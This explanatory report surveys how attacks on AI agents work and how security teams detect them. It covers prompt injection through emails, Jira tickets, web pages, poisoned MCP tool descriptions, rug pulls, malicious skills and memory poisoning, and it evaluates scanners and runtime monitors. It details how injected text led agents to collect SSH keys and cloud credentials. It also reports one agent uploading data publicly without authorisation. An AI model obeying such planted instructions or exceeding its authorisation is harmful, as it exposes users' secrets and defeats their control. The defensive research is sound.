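# Detecting attacks on AI agents with context, static, runtime and incident evidence

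## What does an attack on an AI agent look like, and what evidence does it leave?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a browser, a shell, an email account or a company database. The model decides what to do by reading text, and much of that text comes from strangers, so an attacker can steer an agent with text alone. Security teams look for such attacks in four kinds of evidence. Context evidence is what they know about the user's request, the source of each piece of text and the agent's permissions. Static evidence comes from reading the agent's code, written instructions and settings without running them. Runtime evidence is a record of what the agent did. Incident evidence is records of earlier attacks and the indicators, rules and test cases that analysts draw from them.

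### The agent loop

An agent is a program that runs a loop around a model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run one tool with particular arguments, for instance to list the files in a folder. The program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model answers without requesting another tool, which can take hundreds of calls. Any plan the model makes along the way is also added to the prompt as text.

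According to Anthropic's documentation for its agent toolkit, an agent's context window accumulates the system prompt, the tool definitions, the conversation, and the inputs and outputs of every tool. The window does not reset between steps, so a web page that the agent fetched at step three is still there at step thirty, alongside the user's request, unless the program has summarised it.

Codex labels each item in the prompt with a role, and the roles have an order of priority, with system instructions at the top. But the labels only influence the model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this weakness with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which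 fix in advance what counts as data, so that the database never executes it. A language model has no such separation between data and instructions, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms by who the attacker is. In direct injection the attacker is the user, while in indirect injection it is whoever supplied the outside material that the agent reads. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. David C concludes that developers may never fully prevent either form and should instead limit what a misled model can do.

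### How attackers get in

An attacker can carry out indirect prompt injection without access to the victim's systems, by leaving text where an agent will read it. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, cites EchoLeak as an example: emails with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without any action by the user. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) staged an attack with more steps. They told a coding agent to download and build a program whose README file pointed to a web page containing a hidden prompt. The agent read the computer's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server, in what looked like a step of the build. Injected instructions run with the agent's permissions. When Cato Networks (2025) demonstrated an attack through a customer support ticket, the instructions ran with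 the permissions of the employee whose agent opened the ticket.

An attacker can also supply part of the agent itself, such as a skill, which is an installable package of written instructions, often with code. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a study of malicious skills in public registries, separates attacks in the bundled scripts, which can steal credentials directly, from attacks in the written instructions, which get the agent to misbehave. In both cases, the theft happens during a real task, which helps hide it. For example, *MalSkillBench* (2026) notes that credential access can pass for authentication setup.

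Estimates of how common malicious skills are vary widely with the registries surveyed. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a survey of 98,380 skills from public registries that confirmed 157 as malicious from their behaviour, or under 0.2%, which is best read as a minimum. In ClawHub, a single registry, *SkillGate* (2026) reports 1,184 malicious packages from a campaign in February 2026, while *SKILLLITE* reports over 800. Both put the share at roughly 20%.

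Tools bring a similar risk. Many agents reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface to outside software and data. A program that offers tools this way is an MCP server. The model reads each tool's description when it chooses what to call, and Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) showed that instructions in the description can steer the model. The researchers connected Cursor, an AI code editor, to a server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read the user's SSH private key, a file that lets its holder log in to other machines, and to pass the contents as an extra argument. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation window did not display the key. In a second test, the malicious description changed how the agent used a trusted email tool from another server, so that every message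 went to the attacker.

A server can change a tool after it has been approved, which security researchers call a rug pull. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes servers that swap a harmless description for a poisoned one after a security review, redirect a tool to an attacker's machine, or alter the code behind an unchanged interface. A server can also make the change in steps too small to raise an alarm. According to *ChainWatch* (2026), client programs have no built-in way to detect these changes. Bolin mentions a protocol message that announces a new list of tools, but the server sends that message, so a dishonest server can leave it out.

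Many agents store notes that they retrieve in later sessions, so an attacker can poison an agent's memory in one session and affect what it does in another. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) traces how outside text gets into these notes. The text may simply tell the agent to remember something. It may resemble the facts that the agent has standing instructions to save, or survive when the program condenses a long conversation. An agent that turns finished tasks into reusable procedures may also save a step that the attacker inserted. The agent later treats the entry as trusted knowledge, typically with no reliable record of its origin.

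*MemoryDojo* (2026) writes the mechanism as *c*ₜ = ρ(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ), where *c*ₜ is what the agent recalls at the start of session *t*, *M*ₜ₋₁ is the memory left by the previous session, *x*ₜ is the user's new request, and ρ is the retrieval method. The attacker's original document is not in the formula, so the attacker needs only one successful write to memory. Dash and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of about 50% across two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content could also plant false memories about the user in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, notes that the effect may come weeks later, in an unrelated session, with no detectable anomaly when the memory is written or when it takes effect.

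### One ticket, four kinds of evidence

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detection system that Uber runs over its employees' agents. The paper gives a short example of indirect injection, in which a user asks an agent to summarise a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking work. The agent reads SSH keys and then makes a web request.

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, published in August 2025, describes an attack on the coding agent Cursor through a Jira ticket. Many companies automatically turn emails to a support address into Jira tickets, so anyone who can send an email can add text that a developer's agent may read. Zenity's researcher planted instructions in a ticket and asked Cursor to deal with it. Cursor refused the more explicit versions on security grounds. It complied with a version that didn't name the information sought, found dummy cloud credentials in the user's home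 folder and prepared a web request that would have sent them out. The researcher had switched off automatic approval as a precaution, so Cursor didn't send the request.

Suppose the ticket began as an outside email, the Jira connection itself is sound, and a reviewer examines the case afterwards.

| Evidence | What the reviewer could know | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The user wanted a summary; the ticket's text came from outside the company; the agent had access to private files and the web | Whether the agent did anything except summarise |
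| Static | The Jira server's code and tool descriptions contain nothing malicious; the settings let the agent act without asking | What the ticket said, since it arrived after the inspection |
| Runtime | The agent fetched the ticket, read the keys and contacted an outside address | Whether the user's task called for those steps |
| Incident | Cato Networks and Zenity Labs had already published attacks through tickets | Whether this is another one, if its wording and address are new |

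The runtime record is the most alarming of the four, but an agent setting up a server for its user might also read a key and open a connection. This agent's actions are suspicious when the runtime record is combined with the context, because its task was to summarise a ticket, which does not require a private key.

Even that pairing shows only that the agent strayed. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that OpenAI disclosed as a misaligned action by one of its agents. The agent already had the right data on the local machine but uploaded it to a public website, without authorisation, just to get a web address it could cite. To tell an attack from a mishap like this, a reviewer has to go back to the ticket and look for the instructions.

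How much each kind of evidence matters would change if the attack came by a different route. If the attacker's instructions had been in a tool description, inspecting it before the run could have caught them, unless the server changed the description later. If the attack had used a poisoned memory, the reviewer would need records from the session in which the memory was written, and those may no longer exist.

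### Why endpoint security misses the reason

Most large companies already monitor their computers with endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records processes, file access and network connections. In the ticket case, it could record that a program opened a key file and then contacted a web address. Programs on developers' machines do both every day, and here both happen under the user's own account. The two events would look suspicious to someone who knew the user had asked for a summary, but EDR does not collect that request. The request, the ticket's text and the model's reasoning are in the agent's own files and in encrypted traffic to the company that hosts the model. Li and colleagues therefore built a sensor that reads the session files of agents such as Cursor and Claude Code. It recovers the user's prompts, the agent's reasoning, tool calls and their results, and details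 of the installed software and MCP servers.

The same difficulty applies to more ordinary actions than reading keys. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes to the file in which Linux keeps its scheduled jobs. The write is "benign or malicious only relative to the request that prompted it", and a monitor that records only system activity has no access to the request. If the job is malicious, the harm may begin an hour later, when the operating system's scheduler starts it after the agent has exited.

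Reading only the agent's own log leaves the opposite gap. Bühler and colleagues point out that when an agent runs a helper script, the log contains one command but none of the files the script reads or the hosts it contacts. If the ticket had led the agent to run a script, the agent's log might have contained only one innocent-looking line, while the operating system's record would have included the key file and the outside address. A reviewer needs both records and a way to match them. *ChainWatch* notes that the MCP specification does not require tool calls to be logged, so a record of them may not exist.

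### Four measures

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 agent sessions, of which 20 contain an attack. It raises 64 alerts, 15 on attacks and 49 on harmless sessions. Its recall, the share of attacks it flags, is 15 of 20, or 75%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless sessions it flags, is 49 of 980, or 5%. Its precision, the share of alerts that are attacks, is 15 of 64, or about 23%.

Precision falls as attacks become rarer, even if the detector's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. If one session in 1,000 contains an attack, a detector with 75% recall and a 5% false-positive rate raises 75 correct alerts and 4,995 false ones in 100,000 sessions, so its precision is about 1.5%. Li and colleagues describe malicious events in company traffic as extremely rare, so a test set with a large share of attacks makes a detector's alerts look more trustworthy than they would be in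 use.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. If the agent did what the attacker wanted in 8 of the 20 attacked sessions, the rate is 40%. The rate can change without any change in the detector's recall, because an agent may ignore an injected instruction that the detector misses, and a detector may flag a theft of keys only after the attacker has them. The rate also depends on how hard the attacker tries. A fixed list of test attacks will usually understate what can be achieved by an adaptive attack, which is revised against the particular defence it faces.

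## What can be found before an agent runs anything?

Static inspection can cover a whole registry of skills or MCP servers with little compute and stop a malicious package before anyone installs it. The methods range from searching files for suspicious text to having a language model read the whole package. They differ most in how many pieces of an attack they can connect.

### One skill, five methods

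*MalSkills* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that offers to troubleshoot remote access. Its written instructions, in SKILL.md, tell the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic information. A settings file, config.yaml, holds a server address and a command that copies the user's Amazon cloud credentials into the bundle. A script, post.js, sends the bundle to that server. Together the three files steal the credentials, but no single file describes the theft.

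The simplest inspection searches for signatures. A regular expression is a pattern that matches many variants of a piece of text. YARA, a rule language from malware analysis, combines such patterns with byte sequences and logical conditions, so it also works on compiled programs. In the example, a rule for the path of the credentials file would match config.yaml, and a rule for outgoing web requests would match post.js. Many legitimate cloud tools would match both rules. A narrower rule might match nothing. The simplified version of one pattern printed in *Do Not Mention This to the User* matches only Python requests with the web address on the same line, so it would miss post.js, which is written in JavaScript and takes the address from the settings file.

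Signatures also match harmless text. Hou and Yang (2026), in *SkillSieve*, ran their scanner on 52 packages for Feishu, ByteDance's office software. The scanner's first layer flagged 14. Timestamps in the documentation looked like delayed triggers, long web addresses looked like encoded code, and a mail package quoted an injection phrase as an example of what to block. A language model then cleared 13 of the 14.

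Parsing removes some of these errors. A parser turns source code into a syntax tree, which records the function that each line calls and the arguments it passes. Cisco's Skill Scanner raised a code-injection alert on a Python function that prepares a text pattern, because its name ends in "compile". *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) reports that another scanner took a JavaScript function declaration for code that runs other code. A syntax tree distinguishes both from the code they were mistaken for. In the troubleshooting skill, parsing would show that post.js reads a file and sends a request, but not that the request contains the credentials.

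That takes data-flow tracing, or taint analysis, which marks data at a source and follows it through assignments and function calls to a dangerous action, the sink. For a theft, the source is the secret and the sink is the outgoing request. Wang and colleagues build a graph of the skill's files, the sensitive operations in them, the objects those operations act on and the values that pass between them. In the example, the graph connects the credentials file to the bundle and the bundle to the request. Ordinary tracing tools can't follow the part of this path that runs through a settings file and an English instruction, so MalSkills uses a language model to find the missing connections. The model might infer that a variable named "token" and the phrase "API key" in the instructions refer to the same secret.

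The next step is to compare what the skill does with its stated purpose. This requires a detailed account of its behavior. "Uploads a diagnostic bundle" fits a troubleshooting tool, while "uploads the user's cloud credentials" does not, yet both can describe the same upload. An inspector who skipped the tracing would be comparing the stated purpose with the attacker's own summary of the behavior.

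Finally, a language model can read all three files and judge them together. It can recognise an attack in wording that no rule anticipated, but it also reads text that the attacker wrote to make the files look safe. MalSkills therefore has the model extract facts with line numbers first, and only later judge the assembled graph.

Wang and colleagues measured how much each part of the system contributes, using 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills. The full system had a recall of 92% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Without the model's final judgement, the false-positive rate rose to 49%. Without the rule-based search for sensitive operations, recall fell to 27%, because the model alone detected only the most obvious operations. Without the model's help in that search, the system detected one fewer malicious skill. Wang and colleagues note that the test attacks were already publicly known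 and fairly explicit, so the result may not hold for subtler attacks.

### The survey of 98,380 skills

*Do Not Mention This to the User*, a survey published in February 2026, reports 157 confirmed malicious skills among 98,380. The researchers collected the skills from two community registries in January 2026 and searched their instructions and scripts for 14 patterns. They used regular expressions for all 14 and added GPT-5.2 for three that appear in free text: attempts to override instructions, hidden instructions and manipulative wording. The table shows how many times each pattern occurred in the confirmed malicious skills, 632 instances in all.

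| Stage of attack | Patterns and confirmed instances |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Searching the file system (13); scanning the network (0) |
| Credential access | Collecting keys from environment variables (112); reading credential files (17) |
| Execution | Downloading and running a remote script (159); command injection (5) |
| Evasion | Hidden instructions (16); obfuscated code (15) |
| Exfiltration | Sending data to an outside server (86); leaking data or the agent's context (35) |
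| Impact | Manipulating the agent's behaviour (119); overriding instructions (39); raising privileges (12); excessive permissions (4) |

The patterns flagged 4,287 skills, or 4.4%. The researchers ran each one several times in a sandbox containing fake keys, with a 60-second limit, and recorded network traffic, system calls and file access. In 762 cases they saw something suspicious, such as a fake key leaving the machine. Two researchers then independently reviewed the logs and code of all 762 and confirmed 157, all of which the registries later removed.

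Only 3.7% of static matches led to a confirmed attack. This figure understates the patterns' precision because the sandbox missed some attacks. When the researchers examined 413 of the unconfirmed candidates, they classed 93% as containing dormant triggers that had not gone off within 60 seconds, 5% as legitimate security tools and 2% as missed attacks. A conditional trigger does not prove malice, so the number of malicious skills among the candidates could range from a little over 157 to several thousand. The researchers did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern through the sandbox as a group.

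In the confirmed cases, about 84% of the instances were in SKILL.md and under 9% were in executable code, although one publisher's template, repeated across 85 skills, accounts for more than half of all instances. A skill named math-calculator contained a reverse shell, which gives an attacker remote control of the machine. Another was a copy of a legitimate presentation skill with three added lines telling the agent to run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files to an outside server.

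A skill can also attack through the agent's settings. One skill changed the agent's configuration so that every request meant for Claude went through the attacker's server. Another used hooks, commands that the agent's program runs automatically before or after a tool call, to copy the results of the agent's work.

The survey is better evidence about attacks than about detectors. It reports a precision of 99.6%, but the researchers took the malicious half of the test set from their own confirmed cases. Wang and colleagues, the developers of MalSkills, reran the public version of the survey's pipeline on the 57 of the 157 skills they could still retrieve, and it detected 6. They also note that the pipeline was designed to study the registries, not to serve as a scanner.

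### Dividing the work between rules and models

When patterns alone produce so many candidates, a practical scanner has to decide which questions rules should answer and which a model should answer. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent's open-source scanner AI-Infra-Guard decides this, on the principle of using the cheapest method that can establish the finding.

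Fixed rules can identify the software around an agent, such as model servers and platforms for building agents, and check whether the running version has a known flaw. AI-Infra-Guard has 107 rules for identifying programs and 1,443 for matching them to flaws, covering 75 programs. For example, it recognises the agent-building platform Dify by the title of its web page. Most of the flaw rules compare version numbers, but 87 report a flaw whenever the program is present, whatever its version, so their findings are weaker evidence. Other rules look for exposed settings by requesting the address where a server might publish an agent's MCP configuration, and report a problem only if a properly formed file comes back. These checks contact a running service but do not run the agent.

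A language model checks MCP servers and skills, because matching fixed patterns cannot establish whether a tool's description fits its code. The model follows ten rules written in English, covering flaws such as command injection, credential theft and poisoned tool descriptions. Each rule describes a flaw, its signs in code and the conditions under which the model should not report it. Yang and colleagues devote much of the rules' text to these exclusions because model auditors most often fail by reporting too much. Without the source code, the model can still read the tool names, descriptions and input formats that a server publishes. These would be enough to catch the poisoned addition tool in Invariant Labs' demonstration.

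For skills, AI-Infra-Guard starts with a text search but uses the matches only to decide where to read. A model then explores the package with restricted tools, decodes disguised text and compares the contents with the skill's stated purpose. It labels the skill normal, suspicious or malicious. A malicious skill may include text telling the auditor that the scan is complete. The scanner therefore instructs its model to treat file contents as data, the same kind of soft protection that agents have. It also enforces a hard limit that prevents the model from reading files outside the package.

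Tencent tested the skill scanner with nine language models on SkillTrustBench, a benchmark it developed with the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. Recall ranged from 94.9% to 99.7%. The false-positive rate varied far more, from 1.2% with Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.7% with GPT 5.5, although all nine had the same audit instructions. A registry that changes the scanner's model would therefore need to test the scanner again.

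SkillSieve arranges the methods in a sequence to save money. Its first layer combines about 60 text rules with parsing and checks on the skill's metadata, such as a name that imitates a popular skill. It gives each skill a score between 0 and 1 and passes anything below 0.3 as safe. A model then answers four separate questions about the rest, and the scanner combines the answers into a risk score:

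*R* = 0.35*A* + 0.25*B* + 0.25*C* + 0.15*D*

*A* measures how far the instructions depart from the stated purpose, *B* how poorly that purpose justifies the permissions, *C* signs of concealment and *D* contradictions between files, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Skills that score at least 0.4 go to a jury of three other models, which vote and, if they disagree, receive each other's evidence and vote again. No weight exceeds 0.35, so a high value on one measure alone cannot send a skill to the jury.

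Hou and Yang measured the layers on 390 skills, 55 of them malicious:

| Layers in use | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, parsing and metadata | 100% | 31.6% | 34.2% |
| The above and four questions | 100% | 8.4% | 66.3% |
| The above and the jury | 94.5% | 1.5% | 91.2% |

The first layer passed about 86% of a registry of 49,592 skills without using a model, which lowered the average cost to an estimated $0.006 per skill. This carries a risk because no model reads the skills that the first layer passes. Hou and Yang chose the threshold of 0.3 on the same benchmark, where the lowest-scoring malicious skill scored 0.35, so the perfect recall in the first row is partly a result of that choice.

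An outside test suggests that the risk is real. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) compared five scanners on 556 cases from SkillTrustBench. SkillSieve and a similar scanner labelled over 97% of the cases they missed as safe, which the study attributes to their early filters. Many of these cases were suspicious or insecure skills without obvious signs of malice, which SkillSieve was not mainly designed to find. The comparison also comes from the developers of a competing scanner.

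### Tracing what a model's output can reach

Static inspection can also find weaknesses in agents whose developers are honest. In *TaintP2X*, a paper for the software engineering conference ICSE in April 2026, He, Wang and colleagues look for programs that fail to check a model's output properly before passing it to a dangerous function, such as one that runs a command or queries a database. An attacker who can influence the model's prompt may then be able to control what the function does.

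TaintP2X starts its taint analysis from the model's output instead of the user's input, the conventional starting point, so it does not have to trace data through the model. It uses predefined lists of 97 functions that return model output and 236 dangerous functions, and a language model adds any custom wrappers it finds in a program. TaintP2X follows data forwards from the model calls and backwards from the dangerous functions, and keeps the paths that meet. The language model then discards paths where the prompt is fixed text that no outsider can change, or where the program checks the output adequately before using it.

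TaintP2X found 27 of 35 publicly known flaws of this kind. In a test on 4,772 open-source projects, tracing produced 263 candidate paths, of which 95 were real. The model's review cut the list to 114, of which 78 were real. This raised precision from 36% to 68% but discarded 17 real paths. Across the whole survey, He and colleagues report 101 paths in 75 projects, seven of which developers had confirmed as vulnerabilities when the paper appeared. These findings show where injected text could travel, but not whether anyone has used those routes.

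### Skills from unfamiliar sources

Most of these scores come from test sets that a tool's own developers assembled. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well detection works when the skills come from other sources. They combined 13 public collections and removed duplicates and conflicting labels, leaving 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills. They trained simple classifiers that judge a skill by the words or character sequences in its instructions.

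The researchers split the data into training and test sets in three ways. The random split put skills from the same collection in both sets. A stricter split kept structurally similar malicious skills in the same set. The source-disjoint split reserved whole collections for testing. They scored the classifiers by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1 for each class, malicious and harmless, and averages the two. The best classifier scored 0.932 on the random split, 0.916 on the stricter split and 0.665 on the source-disjoint split.

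The drop came almost entirely from false alarms. On the unfamiliar collections, the classifier still caught 95.6% of malicious skills, but it also flagged 340 of 545 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 62.4% compared with 9.4% on the random split. It had apparently learned the style of the harmless skills in its training data and treated other styles as malicious. The exact rate depends heavily on one collection, which supplied 455 of the 545 harmless skills, but there is some support elsewhere for a drop on unfamiliar skills. When Hou and Yang tested a trained classifier on skills by authors it had not seen, its F1 score fell from 0.918 to 0.671.

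Wang and colleagues ran three existing scanners on the same unfamiliar skills. Cisco's caught 2.5% of the malicious ones, NVIDIA's SkillSpector caught none, and both rarely raised false alarms. SkillFortify caught 25.3% but flagged half of the harmless skills. These figures come from a minimal setup, in which the scanners read only the main instruction file and did not use a language model. In the MalSkills tests, Cisco's scanner used a model and read whole packages, and it reached a recall of 96% with a false-positive rate of 23%. A scanner's performance is therefore hard to predict without knowing its configuration.

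Scanners also disagree on a large scale. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners that cover the skill registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of the 61,990 skills, but only 446 were flagged by all three. Some disagreement is expected because the scanners examine different features, but a user learns little from a single flag.

Precision also falls when malicious skills are rare. MalSkills had a precision of 95% on its balanced test set. In a scan of 150,108 skills from seven registries, it flagged 620, and its developers confirmed 400 of them by hand, or 65%. That is still useful for a registry with people to review the alerts, and 262 of the confirmed skills came from three registries that already had security checks.

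### What static inspection cannot settle

Even the best scanner can't settle some cases, because the package doesn't contain the information needed to decide them. Many operations are dual-use, meaning that legitimate and malicious skills both need them. Yang and colleagues give the example of reading a .env file, where programs often store passwords and keys. This is normal for a skill that manages configuration but suspicious for an unrelated one.

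A skill's stated purpose is less help when honest use and theft look the same. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of research skills, reports that scanner rules repeatedly flagged data theft when a skill read its own API key and called the service the key belonged to. To dismiss such an alert, an inspector has to know who runs the service that the skill calls. Cryptocurrency skills cause similar trouble because they have to handle private keys, and they produced about a third of the false alarms in SkillSieve's second layer.

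Whether a written instruction is harmful may depend on what the agent later decides to do. For example, an instruction to proceed without asking the user is convenient when the agent is formatting a document but dangerous when it is deleting files. An ordinary program's code specifies when each step runs, but in a skill this can depend on the user's request, the agent's plan and the tools it has. MalSkills therefore does not attempt a complete map of when each operation would happen.

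Current scanners struggle even to find such instructions. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026), Cisco's and NVIDIA's scanners together caught about half of the instructions that loosen human oversight, with a precision of 28%. In most configurations, about a quarter of their alerts were for instructions that tighten oversight. The study attributes the poor results to the questions given to the scanners' models, and developers can improve those questions. That would help scanners find the instructions, but an inspector would still not know which task each one will apply to.

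A skill can also fetch its harmful part after approval. Downloading and running a remote script was the most common pattern in the field study, accounting for a quarter of all instances. The inspector sees the script's address but may not see the script that the user's agent will receive, because the server can return something harmless during inspection and something else later. Flagging every such download would also flag many legitimate installers, and such commands triggered many of the 220 MalSkills alerts that reviewers did not confirm. Hou and Yang state that SkillSieve does not cover code that becomes visible only during execution.

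Approval also covers only the version that the inspector read. For an installed skill, a client program can store a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint computed from the files, and require a new inspection when the hash changes. It can do the same for an MCP tool's description. This would expose the simplest rug pulls, but not a change to the code on a remote server.

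## How does a detector tell an attack from an unusual but legitimate task?

Suppose an email from a company's contracts department says that a supplier agreement is ready and that an automated reply confirming receipt is fine. An agent reads the email and sends the reply. If its user had asked it to confirm receipt of finished contracts, the agent has done its job. If the user had asked only for a summary of the inbox, the email has made the agent do something the user never authorised. The email and the reply are the same in both cases, so a detector that examines only the email and the reply cannot tell the cases apart.

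Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested classifiers on 4,200 pairs of emails like this one. Only one email in each pair claimed authority, for instance by stating that company policy had already authorised the assistant to reply. Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, Meta's classifiers for injected text, had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two apart. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so guessing gives 0.5. Developers could probably train a classifier to recognise claims of authority, but it still couldn't distinguish true claims from false ones.

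### The facts that decide a case

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use Helen Nissenbaum's privacy theory, contextual integrity, to sort out the relevant facts. The theory judges a flow of information by who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the conditions under which it may pass. For an agent's action, the sender is whoever originated the request, and the main condition is what the user authorised. In the Jira case, the sender was an outsider and the user had authorised only a summary, so sending the key fails on both counts.

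Permissions are of limited help in telling an attack from a legitimate task, because injected instructions run with the user's own permissions. A check on whether the account may read the key file therefore passes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes indirect injection as a way around authorisation for this reason. The agent's capabilities still affect how urgent an alert is, since an agent with no route to the internet cannot send a key there.

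The user's role can change whether a detector should treat an action as an attack. A penetration tester, hired to attack a company's systems, may have an agent scan the network, try leaked passwords and copy files as proof of entry. The same actions would look like an intrusion in an accountant's session. An agreement listing the permitted systems and dates makes the tester's work legitimate, but it normally isn't in the agent's session. Anyone can type "I am a penetration tester", so a detector has to get the role from the company's records.

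### Comparing each action with the request

The most direct way to use context is to check whether the agent is still working on what the user wanted. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of open-source guardrails that Meta uses in production, one of which, AlignmentCheck, does this. It gives a second language model the user's stated objective and the record of the run so far, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls. This model, prompted with a few examples, looks for contradictions and changes of goal. If it finds that the agent has drifted from the user's objective, LlamaFirewall stops the run.

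Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* describes an agent planning a five-day beach trip. A travel review site contains a hidden comment with instructions to summarise the user's chat history and send it to an outside address. A text filter might miss the comment if its wording is new. AlignmentCheck can still detect that the agent has begun to summarise the chat history, which has nothing to do with flights or hotels, and stop the agent before it sends the request.

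According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary of Meta's tests, AlignmentCheck detected 83% of attacks in a private dataset, with a false-positive rate of 2.5%. If one session in 1,000 were an attack, those rates would mean stopping about 30 harmless sessions for every attack detected. LlamaFirewall, which uses AlignmentCheck and a text filter together, cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.7% on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks. Chennabasappa and colleagues call AlignmentCheck "still experimental".

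The check also has to allow many steps that no user would think to mention. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, the documentation for a similar guardrail, lists actions the guardrail should flag, such as deleting files without being asked or returning bank details in answer to a question about the weather. The guardrail allows related actions that help with the user's goal, even if they are a poor way to reach it. An attacker can exploit this by choosing an action that resembles a step of the task.

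Another version of the check tests whether the user's task or the retrieved material caused an action. *APEX* (2026) describes a method that runs the agent a second time on the same retrieved material but replaces the user's task with a neutral one. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the material probably caused it, because the user's task was absent from the second run.

Comparing actions with the request fails when the attacker changes a detail of something the user asked for. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to submit a contact form with a name and message, but a hidden field on the page directs the message to the attacker. The agent fills in the form and clicks "Submit" as requested, so a check that examines only the click misses the attack. The paper proposes checking the form's fields before submission and, if the user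 never named the recipient, showing them the address with refusal as the default. This depends on the user reading the warning, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) points out that frequent confirmation requests wear people down.

### Labelling text by its origin

FIDES, a system from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, does not need to recognise an attack. It attaches two labels to every piece of data. An integrity label records whether the source is trusted, and a confidentiality label records who may read the data. Tools supply the labels with the data they return. For example, a search of a company database might return trusted, confidential text, while a web search returns untrusted, public text.

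FIDES then carries the labels through each step. If a step combines inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ into an output *y*, the output's label is

ℓ(*y*) = ℓ(*x*₁) ⊔ ℓ(*x*₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*x*ₙ)

where ⊔ gives the least restrictive label that still respects the restrictions on every input. One untrusted input makes the output untrusted. If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. Before a consequential tool call, fixed code compares the labels with a policy. For example, a user might ask for a summary of project emails to send to a manager, and one of the emails might tell the agent to forward private mail to a stranger. The agent's context now contains untrusted text, so the policy forbids it to email an outside address, however persuasive the instruction is.

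Applying this rule strictly would stop much ordinary work, because one web page would make the rest of the session untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the main model only the variables' names. When the task requires a fact from a variable, a second model without tools reads the text and answers in a fixed format, such as a date or a yes or no. The fixed format leaves little room for an injected instruction.

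With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. Some attacks succeeded with the policies off, so hiding text in variables was not enough by itself. When Costa and colleagues enforced the policies, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the policies off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks.

Tracking data by origin depends on giving each piece of data the right label and keeping that label attached. Some labels need detailed rules, as in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), which treats a terminal window as trusted until it displays something the user did not write, such as a downloaded file. The Hacker News' *New Attacks Trick OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that OpenClaw had put contact names and location labels in the main body of the prompt, where outsiders' text mixed with the rest. The developers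 moved them to a separate channel for untrusted data after the security company Imperva reported the problem. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that an implementation of CaMeL, another system that tracks data by origin, lost the label when a model extracted a value from a tool's result, so the policy treated the attacker's value as safe.

A label can correctly identify the source of a message without showing what the sender intends. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) considers a company that trusts email from its own staff. An attacker inside the company can send the same malicious instruction as an outsider and pass the check. A legitimate task may also need a value from an untrusted source. For example, an agent paying a bill usually has to take the account number from the bill itself.

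Confidentiality labels can block legitimate work too. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses an agent that drafts a reply using private notes. An injected instruction can make the model quote the notes in the reply. A monitor that enforces the labels blocks that reply, but it also blocks the reply of an agent that behaved properly, because both draw on the notes.

### Checking actions against written policies

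Some rules apply regardless of what the user wants. For example, a hospital may forbid administrative staff to see diagnoses. In *GuardAgent*, Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built an agent that checks another agent's actions against such rules. Their guard agent receives the rules in ordinary language, the user's input, a description of the agent it guards, and a log of that agent's reasoning and actions.

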